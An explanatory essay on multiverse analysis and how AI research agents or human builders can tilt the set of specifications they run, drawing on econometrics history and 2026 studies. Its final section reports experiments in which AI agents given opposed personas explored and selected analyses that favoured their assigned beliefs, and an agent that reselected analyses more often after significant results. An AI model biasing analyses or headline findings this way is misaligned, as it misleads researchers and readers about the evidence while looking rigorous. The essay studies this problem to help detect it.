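# Selective Construction of the Specification Space by AI Research Agents

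## How a multiverse analysis is built, and what AI agents change

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs every defensible version of a data analysis, instead of one, and reports all the results. Psychologists and statisticians introduced the method in the 2010s to counter selective reporting, the habit of trying several analyses and publishing the one that came out best. Listing and running hundreds of analyses took more skilled labour than most research teams had. AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision, have removed much of that labour. They also raise a new worry, called selective construction of the specification space. Whoever draws up the list of analyses could fill it with ones that favour a preferred answer, then run the whole list and report every result honestly.

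### The terms, on one example

Social scientists have long argued about whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They often use data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries six questions about what their government should provide, such as jobs, health care and pensions. To estimate the effect from these data, a researcher must first choose how to measure immigration and support. Immigration can be measured as the stock (immigrants as a share of the population) or the flow (the net change in the stock). Support for the welfare state can be measured by the answer to any one of the six questions.

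A point like this, where two or more choices are defensible, is a fork, and the choices are its options. A specification is one complete analysis that takes one option at every fork, such as estimating the effect of immigrant stock on support for public pensions. Two immigration measures and six questions make 2 × 6 = 12 specifications. A third fork is whether to compare all the countries with one another or to add country fixed effects, which absorb the stable differences between countries so that only change within each country counts. This fork doubles the number to 24. The choices of control variables, countries, survey years and statistical model each multiply the number again, and ten forks with three options each give 59,049 combinations.

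Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices an analyst may make here without breaking any rule. A researcher can use them, knowingly or not, to reach a wanted result. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that undisclosed flexibility of this kind pushes the rate of false positives far above the 5% that psychologists nominally accept. If immigration had no effect at all, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would still turn up at least one significant result 46% of the time. Specifications that share a dataset overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%. Readers cannot easily object to the choice afterwards, because such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory, as Short et al. (2026) observe in a guide to multiverse methods.

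The specification space contains all the defensible specifications for a question and a dataset, whether or not anyone has listed them. The specification set is the part of that space that somebody has listed and run. In the immigration example, *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) counts four immigration measures rather than two when alternative data sources are included. Four measures and six questions make 24 specifications, so a researcher who ran the original twelve would have covered half of them and could not tell from those results what the other half would show.

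### The steps

Steegen et al. (2016) gave the multiverse analysis its name and worked through it on a published finding. In a 2013 psychology article, Durante, Rae and Griskevicius had reported that single women were less religious when they were at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more so. In the first of two studies, with 275 women, the p-value was 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and by convention a result below 0.05 is statistically significant.)

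The first step is to list the forks and the options. Steegen et al. found five forks in the preparation of the data alone:

- which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility (five options, all from the original researchers' own publications)
- how to estimate when the next period starts (two options in the first study)
- how to sort the women into single and committed (three)
- whether and how to exclude women with irregular cycles (three)
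- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two)

These options multiply out to 180 combinations. The second step is to drop the ones that make no sense. For instance, it is inconsistent to exclude women by the cycle length they reported but predict their next period from a cycle length computed another way. Removing 60 combinations for reasons like this left 120.

Then the researcher runs all of them. In the first study, only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result, and the other p-values ranged from 0.05 to 1. The finding was more robust in the second study, with 502 women, where 88 of 210 combinations (42%) were significant. Those results also depended on how one answer to the relationship question was classified. The answer read "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a committed one. When Steegen et al. counted these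 women as committed, the effect on religiosity mostly disappeared. So researchers can use a multiverse analysis to see how fragile a finding is and to find what to fix, in this case a badly worded question.

In *Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson arrived at much the same procedure and added a way to plot the results. They ask for specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. A specification curve sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the options that produced each one beneath it, so readers can see which options tend to give small or large estimates. Their best-known example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five forks, including which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates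 ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and most had the sign the original researchers had predicted, but only 37 were significant.

Simonsohn and his co-authors also test the curve as a whole. The 1,728 specifications share data, so their results are not independent evidence. To account for this, the analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, which destroys any real link between name and deaths, and reruns every specification on the shuffled data. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names and deaths are unrelated, and the analyst compares the real curve with those.

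Researchers usually summarize a specification curve with the median estimate, the share of estimates with one sign, and the share that are significant. For a published finding, the last two combine into the survival rate, the share of specifications that keep the published sign and stay significant. The share that keep the sign can be much higher than the survival rate. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, reassessed ten papers from a management journal, and in one of them all 216 specifications kept the published sign but only 30% survived. They also compare survival rates across the options of a single fork. In the same paper, the conclusion survived in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so a reader who accepts the conclusion has to accept that definition.

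For a specification curve on the immigration question, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents produce more than 6,000 specifications on the survey data and kept the 4,392 that passed a methodological review. The median estimate was slightly negative, at −0.0017, and 71% of the estimates were below zero. The choice between immigrant stock and immigrant flow as the measure mattered most. Specifications that used stock tended strongly to find that immigration erodes support for welfare, while those that used flow leaned the other way.

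### What happens when many people analyse the same data

The original argument for multiverse analysis was that a single analysis hides how much its result depends on arbitrary choices. Most of the evidence on the size of this dependence came from many-analyst studies, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median odds ratio of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior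 beliefs explained much of the variation in their results.

The immigration example comes from the next large study. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave the survey data to 73 teams, who sent back 1,261 statistical models, no two identical. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Of the teams' verdicts, 54 rejected the hypothesis that immigration reduces support, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues coded 107 common decisions, but the most informative ones explained only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results.

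Engzell objects that the study tested several hypotheses at once. A country's stock of immigrants differs from its recent inflow, and attitudes to pensions differ from attitudes to housing, so it would be odd if the results had all agreed. Engzell adds that most of the estimates fall in a narrow band around zero, which agrees with the earlier published study that the teams began by reproducing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate the ordinary situation of a social scientist with a loosely worded hypothesis and some suitable data, not to find the best test of the hypothesis. Both points seem right. Sixteen teams evidently shared Engzell's view, since they treated stock and flow as separate tests and gave a verdict on each, which is why 73 teams produced 89 verdicts. The objection also applies to multiverse analysis. If two specifications have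 different estimands (the exact quantities they aim to estimate), their results may differ without contradicting each other.

In a larger study in finance, *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. A standard error measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of the data, and they coined "nonstandard error" for the extra uncertainty from differences between researchers. This error was sizable, and the participants underestimated it. It was smaller for higher-quality research, and rounds of peer review reduced it.

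For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, which addresses the possible criticism that organisers of such projects pick contentious questions and messy datasets. They and their collaborators recruited 457 analysts, at least five for each study, who carried out 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well. Only 34% fell within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, a scale that expresses effects in standard deviations, and only 57% fell within 0.20. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst upheld the original conclusion.

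Reversals were rare, so this is a milder picture than the immigration study gives, and probably a fairer one for social science in general. It may slightly overstate how robust the literature is, because the organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose original results they could not reproduce. Five analysts are also too few to show the full range of defensible results for any one study. Szaszi, in the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings*, calls for wider use of both many-analyst and multiverse methods, especially on questions that matter to science or society.

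### What it costs now

The amount of work involved limited wider use. By Gao and Xiao's account, the finance study took 343 researchers and roughly 27 person-years. A multiverse analysis needs far fewer people, but somebody still has to think of the options, write the code for each and check it.

An AI analyst, a language-model agent that writes and runs a complete data analysis, does this cheaply. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, each agent ran about 100 specifications in ten rounds of ten. A run took around 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or 1.6 cents per specification. Mapping the immigration question with these agents cost about $100.

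Gao and Xiao built a system that works more like an audit, starting from a published paper with its data and code. One agent reproduces the published estimate, another lists the analytic choices that could have been made differently, a third judges the options, and others run the remaining combinations and check the code. The ten assessments cost between $28 and $96 each, with a median of $56, and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. The dollar figures cover model use at list prices and exclude the time people spent setting up the work and reading the results.

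Comparing $56 with 27 person-years overstates the change, because the $56 paid for a check on one paper, while the 27 person-years went into the separate judgements of 164 teams. Gao and Xiao also ran a fairer comparison, a pilot modelled on the finance study, in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses about market quality and then revised their work in two further stages. It cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The pilot was far cheaper than the human study, though 150 agents may not bring as many independent views to a question as 164 human teams.

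The agents also took over listing the forks, which people used to do by hand. Steegen et al. and Simonsohn et al. each drew up their own list of five. For Gao and Xiao's ten papers, an agent proposed 10 to 28 forks per paper, with 138 to 266 options. There were too many combinations to run them all, so the system crossed only the four to eight forks that another agent judged most consequential and held the others at a default.

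The inventors of the method knew that the list of specifications depends on who writes it. Steegen et al. described their own list as one subset of a larger multiverse, and Simonsohn et al. wrote that "different researchers draw different circles" around the specifications they consider valid. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the survival rate does not count specifications that no agent proposed. Even when running every analysis on the list costs only a few dollars, the results still depend on who chose the analyses.

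## The argument that running everything only moves the choice

A researcher who reports a multiverse analysis chooses a list of specifications and must accept whatever results it produces, rather than choosing a single result to report. According to the relocation argument, choosing the list can influence the findings as much as choosing the result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) includes "selective construction of the multiverse" among the field's persistent problems.

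The builder is the person or agent that decides which specifications enter the set. The argument has four premises:

1. Every summary of a multiverse analysis depends on which specifications are in the set and how much weight each one gets.
2. The research question and the data do not settle which specifications belong in the set.
3. The builder can foresee, or find out, which options push the result which way.
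4. A reader who sees every result still cannot see the specifications that nobody proposed.

The four premises are enough to show that the builder keeps some discretion over the answer. A stronger conclusion is that multiverse analysis has no advantage, so someone who reads every result in the set depends as much on the builder's choices as someone who reads one hand-picked analysis. This conclusion also requires that control over a set be as complete, and as hard to detect, as control over a single result.

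### A worked example

In a version of the immigration question with invented numbers, each estimate is the sum of contributions from three forks. Measuring immigration by its flow adds 2, and measuring it by its stock subtracts 2. Including country fixed effects adds 1, and leaving them out subtracts 1. One list of control variables adds 0.5, and the other subtracts 0.5. The four flow specifications then give 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the four stock specifications give −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. Half the estimates are positive, and the median is 0.

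Now the builder adds a second flow measure, perhaps the same migration figures from another statistical agency, which behaves exactly like the first, and then adds a third. Alternatively, the builder decides that flow is the proper measure and drops stock.

| Measures in the set | Specifications | Share positive | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flow, one stock | 8 | 50% | 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
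| Two flow, one stock | 12 | 67% | 1.0 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| Three flow, one stock | 16 | 75% | 1.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| Flow only | 4 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

The builder runs the whole set and discloses every result each time, so anyone who checks the code will find nothing hidden. With *k* flow measures and *m* stock measures, the share of positive estimates is *k*/(*k* + *m*), so nine flow measures and one stock measure would make it 90%. The median is harder to change, and stays at 1.5 however many flow measures the builder adds after the third.

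An obvious repair is to weight by family, but somebody must define the families. If the flow measures together get half the weight and the stock measures get the other half, the share of positive estimates returns to 50% no matter how many flow measures there are. But a builder could argue that net migration and asylum applications are different things, which would make two flow families and one stock family. Weighting the three families equally puts the share back at 67%.

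### How well the premises hold up

The percentage of positive specifications depends on which specifications are in the set and how they are weighted. If the set contains at least one positive and one negative estimate, some choice of weights will produce any percentage between 0 and 100. So "75% of specifications are positive" does not mean that the effect has a 75% chance of being positive. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) formalizes the method. In its version, the researcher usually draws up the set, and the frequencies within it cannot be directly interpreted as probabilities.

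The choice of specifications can also tilt the results against a finding. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), on multiverse analysis in computational social science, calls this choice the most consequential decision in the procedure. Someone who wants a result to look robust can add many nearly identical specifications, and someone who wants it to look fragile can add questionable ones. *IPMAN* (2026), on how to plot multiverse results, cites a political science multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas with 3.6 billion specifications, but size does not protect against tilt. In the worked example, adding twenty yes-or-no forks that have no effect on the estimate would turn the 16 specifications into almost 17 million, and 75% of them would still be positive.

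The premise that the question and the data do not determine the set rests on the builder having to judge which specifications are valid. As Bertran and colleagues concede about their own screening, any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards one picks. Gao and Xiao point out that many empirical questions have no uniquely best specification, but that alone would not give the builder any discretion, because the set could contain every valid specification.

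*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) illustrates how many such judgements even a careful builder makes. It runs two multiverse analyses of how team size affects the disruptiveness of research, each on a different set of specifications. The first set has 320 specifications and covers the modelling differences in a published dispute. Every specification controls for publication year and research field, half exclude outliers, and all use versions of the disruption index that the researchers considered equally valid. These decisions are sensible, but the data could not have determined them. Basing the set on a dispute keeps the builder from choosing its limits by preference, but the set then covers only what the disputants happened to argue about.

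Discretion over which specifications to include has limits. Some combinations of options are logically inconsistent, and theory sometimes rules out others. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that a multiverse analysis can mislead when its options are not interchangeable.

The builder can often foresee how a choice will affect the results just by reading earlier work. For example, the specification curve that Miao and colleagues drew for the immigration question shows that results using stock lean one way and results using flow lean the other. Finding this out from scratch is nearly as easy, since at their prices all eight analyses in the worked example would cost about 13 cents. The evidence on whether AI agents use such knowledge is mixed so far. An agent in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when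 the result was significant, but in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) an instruction to look for supportive results barely changed the estimates.

A set can also be lopsided without anyone intending it. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, each family of models had stable preferences for particular measures. A builder who relies on one model may therefore end up with the equivalent of three flow measures and one stock measure without realizing it.

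The premise about unseen specifications has some direct support. Bertran and colleagues had AI analysts produce thousands of complete analyses, and sorted the analysts' choices into a fixed list of categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered fell outside that list, and gives an example in which a missing decision changed the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues had the full code and no reason to hide anything. An ordinary reader, who sees only the choices the builder wrote down, would find it much harder to notice a missing one.

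It matters whether the builder rejected an option or never thought of it. The system built by Gao and Xiao crossed only some of the forks it proposed. A reader could ask for the full list of proposed forks, but it would not include options that no one had proposed.

### Ways to tilt a set

A builder who wants a positive answer in the worked example has at least five ways to get closer to one:

- Omit an option. Without the stock measure, every estimate is positive.
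- Add near-duplicates. Each extra flow measure raises the share of positive estimates, and each looks like extra thoroughness.
- Hold a fork at a default. If the builder always includes fixed effects, on the ground that this is standard practice, the four remaining estimates are 3.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Half are still positive, but the median has risen from 0 to 1.0.
- Narrow the estimand. The builder can restate the question as the effect of recent arrivals. The stock specifications then answer some other question, and it becomes correct to exclude them.
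- Stop listing early. Suppose a second stock measure exists as well. A builder who lists flow, stock and a second flow measure, and stops there, reports 67%. One more entry would have brought the figure back to 50%.

Each of these choices can also have a legitimate reason. Engzell, for example, would have good reason to separate stock from flow. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* requires all the specifications to share an estimand, since otherwise the spread of results partly reflects a change of question. Gao and Xiao held forks at a default to keep the number of runs manageable. So a reader usually cannot tell from a finished set of specifications whether the builder biased it, only where bias could have entered.

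### The precedent in econometrics

Economists had much the same argument in the 1980s. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and reported the one or several they liked. As a remedy, he proposed extreme bounds analysis, which Simonsohn et al. list among the forerunners of the specification curve.

The analyst first picks the effect of interest, then sorts the explanatory variables into those that must stay in the model and "doubtful" ones that could drop out. The method finds the lowest and highest estimates of that effect that can result from dropping the doubtful variables, keeping them or combining them in any proportions. The finding is robust if the interval between these two estimates excludes zero, and fragile if it includes zero.

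No one has to run all these regressions, because a formula gives the bounds. Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, sets it out. Let *b*₁ be the estimate with all the doubtful variables in the model and *b*₀ the estimate with all of them out. The bounds are

(*b*₁ + *b*₀)/2 ± ½√(*V* × *q* × *F*)

where *q* is the number of doubtful variables, *F* is the test statistic for dropping them all at once, and *V* is the variance they add to the estimate by overlapping with the variable of interest. The interval is narrow if the doubtful variables do little to explain the outcome, or if they have little to do with the variable of interest.

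Leamer tried the method on whether executions deter murder, using murder rates from 44 American states in 1950. An ordinary regression with all the variables gave an estimate of about 13 murders prevented per execution, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who held different views about which variables were doubtful. In the table, negative numbers mean murders prevented per execution.

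| Imagined researcher | Variables treated as doubtful | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | All except punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Social | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | All except the probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Punishment and social | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Punishment | −17.32 | 4.10 |

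The right winger and the rational maximizer can both correctly report that deterrence is a robust finding. The other three have to report that executions might increase murders. All five use the same data and method, and none of them hides a result.

The direction of the tilt is also predictable. Moving a variable onto the doubtful list can widen the interval but never narrow it, so a builder who wants a robust finding has reason to call as few variables doubtful as possible. The rational maximizer, who doubts only the social variables, gets the narrowest interval of the five. The right winger also doubts the economic variables and gets a wider interval that contains the rational maximizer's.

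Leamer wanted researchers to report how conclusions follow from assumptions ("The mapping is the message"), but he accepted that they would still have to decide which assumptions were worth reporting. He also worried about "what inferential monsters lurk beyond our immediate field of vision". He advised asking, before looking at the data, what one would do if the estimate came out with the wrong sign. If a missing variable comes to mind, it belongs on the list from the start. After comparing the five intervals from the murder data, he judged any inference about deterrence from them too fragile to believe.

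In the discussion paper *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, McAleer and Pagan found in Leamer's extreme bounds analysis a degree of arbitrariness that "exactly parallels the selective reporting of regressions it was designed to supplant". This is the argument that running everything only moves the choice, made decades before AI research agents existed. With Paul Volker, they extended the criticism in a 1985 journal article, *What will take the con out of econometrics?*, which traces the extreme bounds to highly arbitrary restrictions on the model. By Ericsson's summary, they also found that whether a result counts as robust depends on which variables the analyst classes as doubtful, a finding that Leamer's own table supports.

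McAleer, Pagan and Volker wanted economists to start from a general model, simplify it and test the result rigorously. That approach suits problems with one best model. When several models are equally defensible, the analyst still has to choose one, and the reader sees less than Leamer's table would have shown.

Extreme bounds have an advantage over the usual summaries of a specification curve because near-duplicates cannot move them. In the worked example, the bounds are −3.5 and 3.5 whether the builder includes one flow measure or nine. But a single bad specification can set a bound, so a hostile critic can make almost any finding look fragile. Simonsohn et al. also describe a later version that judges a relationship by a weighted average of the tests across all the models. This reduces the influence of any one specification but brings back the question of who sets the weights.

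### Whether anything has been gained

The strong conclusion already looks doubtful in the worked example. Someone who runs a single analysis can report 3.5, and readers can't tell that −3.5 was equally available. Someone who pads the specification set until 75% of its estimates are positive still has to publish four negative ones, and the chart beneath the curve will show that all four used the stock measure.

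Reporting results by fork weakens the argument further. All the flow estimates are positive and all the stock estimates are negative in every version of the set that includes both, so padding the set doesn't change that comparison. Steegen et al. described helping to identify the choices that matter most as part of the method's purpose. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzed a study with 12 hypotheses, and one fork was the length of the time period. With 7-day periods, no specification confirmed more than six of the hypotheses. The only specifications that confirmed all 12 used 45-day periods. A reader can now ask whether 45 days is the right length, which is a question about software projects, regardless of how many specifications fell on each side.

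Padding at one fork can still distort a breakdown by another. In the original eight specifications, half of those with fixed effects are positive. After the builder adds a second flow measure, the figure is 67%, even though nothing about fixed effects has changed. Comparing specifications that differ at only one fork is safer. Adding fixed effects raises the estimate by 2 for every combination of measure and controls, however much padding the builder adds. In real data the difference would vary between combinations, and readers would need to see individual specifications to follow it. *IPMAN* argues that the current ways of plotting multiverse results serve such readers badly, so in practice they do not get the full benefit of this comparison.

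A unanimous set is also harder to fake than a lopsided one. If the set includes a single stock measure, padding can raise agreement to 90% or 99% but never to 100%. To reach unanimity, the builder has to remove every contrary option, and a critic can then break it with one defensible specification of the opposite sign. The value of unanimity therefore depends on how widely the builder searched. Leamer's right winger also had a unanimous set, after declaring the punishment variables beyond doubt.

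Specifications can also agree and still be wrong. Ericsson constructs a case in which the outcome depends on a variable that every model leaves out. If that variable is correlated with the one of interest, the models can agree closely on a wrong number. In another of Ericsson's cases, the true effect is 1 and the correct model is in the set, but the bounds run from −0.5 to 1.0, so the finding counts as fragile. With 100 observations, the correct model would estimate the effect with a standard error of only 0.12. The disagreement comes entirely from a model that wrongly drops a variable, and a reader who could identify that model should discard it and believe the correct one.

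What tells most against the strong conclusion, I'd suggest to anyone weighing it, is that outsiders can extend a set.

A critic who has the data can run the missing option and see what happens, without proving that the builder had a motive or reconstructing how the builder searched. If a set has a single flow measure and every estimate is positive, adding one stock measure cuts the share of positive estimates to 50%. The builder's list of forks makes such gaps easier to spot because it shows what the builder considered.

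Software can help find the gaps. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to recover forks from finished analyses without a predefined list. A language model picks out each concrete decision in the code and the written report, then groups equivalent decisions into options and mutually exclusive options into forks. A person settles the unclear cases. The system also flags "silent" decisions, which appear in the code but not in the report.

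Adding specifications to a set can support a finding as well as undermine it. Bertran and colleagues took one team's documented specification from the football referee study and had AI analysts fill in whatever the team had left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had made little difference. But a critic can never show that no omissions remain, and Leamer's worry about monsters out of sight applies to the critic's list too.

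### Cheap analyses help both sides

Rebuilding someone else's set of specifications used to take more work than most critics could spare. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 324 papers. For each one, AI agents reproduce the main estimate, build a grid of alternative specifications, run them all and count how many keep the direction of the paper's claim. The researchers forbid the agents that prepare the data to estimate any treatment effect, and the grid is final before the first alternative runs, so that results cannot influence the choice of analyses. No agent may read a published critique or replication of the paper. The agents still choose which specifications to include, but they did not write the paper, and they choose before seeing the alternative results.

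At the prices Miao and colleagues paid, the original builder could also run twenty candidate sets of about 100 specifications each for about $34. The builder could then publish whichever set had the highest survival rate, which would raise the risk of a false positive much as trying twenty single analyses would. Readers would see one complete and honest multiverse analysis and would not know about the other nineteen.

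Whether the builder or the critic gains more probably depends on who can access the data. If the data and code are public, a critic can run the specifications missing from a tilted set for a few dollars, and the builder has to expect that. If the data are confidential, only people with access can run them, and the builder may be the only one.

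## Whether agents tilt the set towards a preferred answer

An AI agent that builds a specification set can easily find out how each option shifts the result. It is less clear whether the agent would use this knowledge to favour one answer without being asked. In 2026 several research groups tested this by giving agents the same data but telling them different things.

### Agents with opposed beliefs

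Miao and colleagues gave their agents a belief but did not ask for any particular result. They picked four questions on which published research disagrees: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, each a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions. The anti-immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. For immigration and coffee, the two personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. For social media and gut bacteria, one believed in an effect and the other doubted it. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

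Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, 160 in all, and all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications, revising its approach as results came in, and then chose one of the 100 as its headline finding. The comparisons cover the 137 headline findings that passed a methodological review.

On immigration, the two groups of agents tended to report opposite effects. Each estimate is the change in the probability of supporting a welfare programme when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates were 2.0 percentage points higher on average. This gap was 72% of the 2.8-point gap among 42 human teams with a known stance who had analysed the same survey. The pattern was the same on the other three questions. For example, agents that believed in coffee's benefits reported more favourable effects of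 coffee, and agents that believed social media is harmful reported larger effects of social media. A rerun of the immigration experiment with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also produced a gap.

The agents' estimates differed more in statistical significance than in size. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. The average gap in Z statistics was 5.7 among the agents and 0.6 among the human teams. This kind of tilt would affect a survival rate more than a median, because the survival rate counts only significant estimates.

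### What agents try and what they report

A headline finding can lean towards a belief because the agent tried favourable analyses (exploration) or because it picked a favourable one from those it had tried (selection). The difference matters for multiverse analysis because an agent that had to publish all 100 of its specifications could tilt the set only through exploration.

To separate exploration from selection, Miao and colleagues averaged the ten estimates from each round and then averaged across all the agents with the same persona. The gap for a round is the difference between the two personas' averages. They counted the growth in the gap from round 1 to round 10 as exploration, and further growth between round 10 and the headline findings as selection. With invented numbers, if the gap were 0.001 in round 1, 0.009 in round 10 and 0.020 among the headline findings, exploration would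 account for 0.008 and selection for 0.011. For the questions about whether an effect exists, they ignored the sign of each estimate and compared sizes.

On all four questions, the gap was close to zero in round 1 and grew over the next nine rounds. It was even wider among the headline findings. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

The round 10 gap somewhat overstates the tilt in a full set, which would also include the early, balanced rounds. If the gap grew linearly from zero, the average over all 100 specifications would be half the round 10 figure. The two personas' specification curves on immigration also overlapped heavily, with the agents drawing on much the same analyses in different proportions.

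Those proportions favoured the agents' beliefs. Across the 4,392 specifications in the immigration curve, after adjustment for the other choices, using immigrant stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, enough to turn an even chance into about 10%. Using immigrant flow multiplied them by 5.3, enough to turn an even chance into about 84%. The odds of using flow were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4), and their odds of using stock were 0.62 times as high (0.45 to 0.84). If the anti-immigration agents had used stock in 70% of their specifications, the pro-immigration agents would have used it in about 59%. This tilt is moderate, but it is in the choice that affects the answer most. Across all the options in the curve, those that pro-immigration agents favoured tended to give more positive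 results (a rank correlation of 0.72).

The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents with opposite personas ran nearly the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent negative effect. Only the pro-immigration agent had a reason to keep looking. It attributed the negative estimates to differences between countries and decided to add country and year fixed effects. Many economists would approve of that decision, and a reader who saw only the final analysis would have no reason to suspect it. It was not a reliable way to get a positive answer, since specifications with country fixed effects leaned slightly negative in the full curve.

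An outsider with enough results can predict the sign of an estimate quite well. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from a description of the specification. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. The figure for a new specification may be lower, because the test set could include specifications very similar to those in the training set. Even so, a builder who has run a few thousand specifications would be able to predict the sign of the next estimate fairly well.

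### Whether seeing results causes the tilt

In round 1, agents with opposed beliefs picked their first ten specifications and got nearly the same estimates on average. This suggests that the tilt arises mainly once agents see results. If they had known beforehand which options favoured their side, and had wanted to use them, some gap should have appeared in that round. This is an inference from the timing, since the experiment had no group of agents that worked without seeing their results.

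An experiment on shuffled data supports the inference. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes. On the real data, an agent could choose flow because it knew from earlier research that flow tends to give positive estimates. That knowledge is useless on the shuffled data, where an agent can get the answer it prefers only by luck or by looking at what each option produces. The agents still reported opposed findings, with a gap of 0.008, or 40% of the gap on the real data. Some or all of that gap could have come from selection rather than exploration, but selection also requires seeing the results.

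The gap may also have grown because the agent was repeatedly reminded of its perspective on the question. The instructions asked it to recall that perspective at the start of every round, so by round 10 it had received ten reminders and written a good deal of commentary in character. There was no gap in round 1, after one reminder, which counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because repetition may have a cumulative effect. The first ten specifications may also have been the standard ones that any analyst would try, with less usual options coming later. An experiment that kept the reminders but hid the estimates would separate these explanations.

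### A disputed human benchmark

The comparison with human researchers is less solid than the 72% figure suggests. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses 1,253 estimates from 71 teams in the many-analyst study on immigration. Before the teams began, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

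Borjas and Breznau found that combinations of five design decisions in the teams' specifications accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams. The original study had found no effect of researchers' characteristics, and they attribute this to its use of the specification as a control. If researchers' beliefs affect their estimates through the specifications they choose, comparing only teams with similar specifications removes that effect.

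Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers and then disputed them. They report that the way Borjas and Breznau coded a variable effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With the coding corrected, the effect of ideology is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears if one builds the outcome and weights the estimates as the original study did. According to a Substack post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, ideology had no detectable effect in 81 of the 84 models the critics ran. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

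Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. The count of 81 out of 84, like any such count, depends on who built the set. The decision whether to adjust for discipline matters a great deal, since the effect appears only with that adjustment. Borjas and Breznau regard discipline as a confounder, because training may shape both a researcher's politics and their methods. Anyone who agrees will give little weight to models that leave discipline out, but the coding problem would remain.

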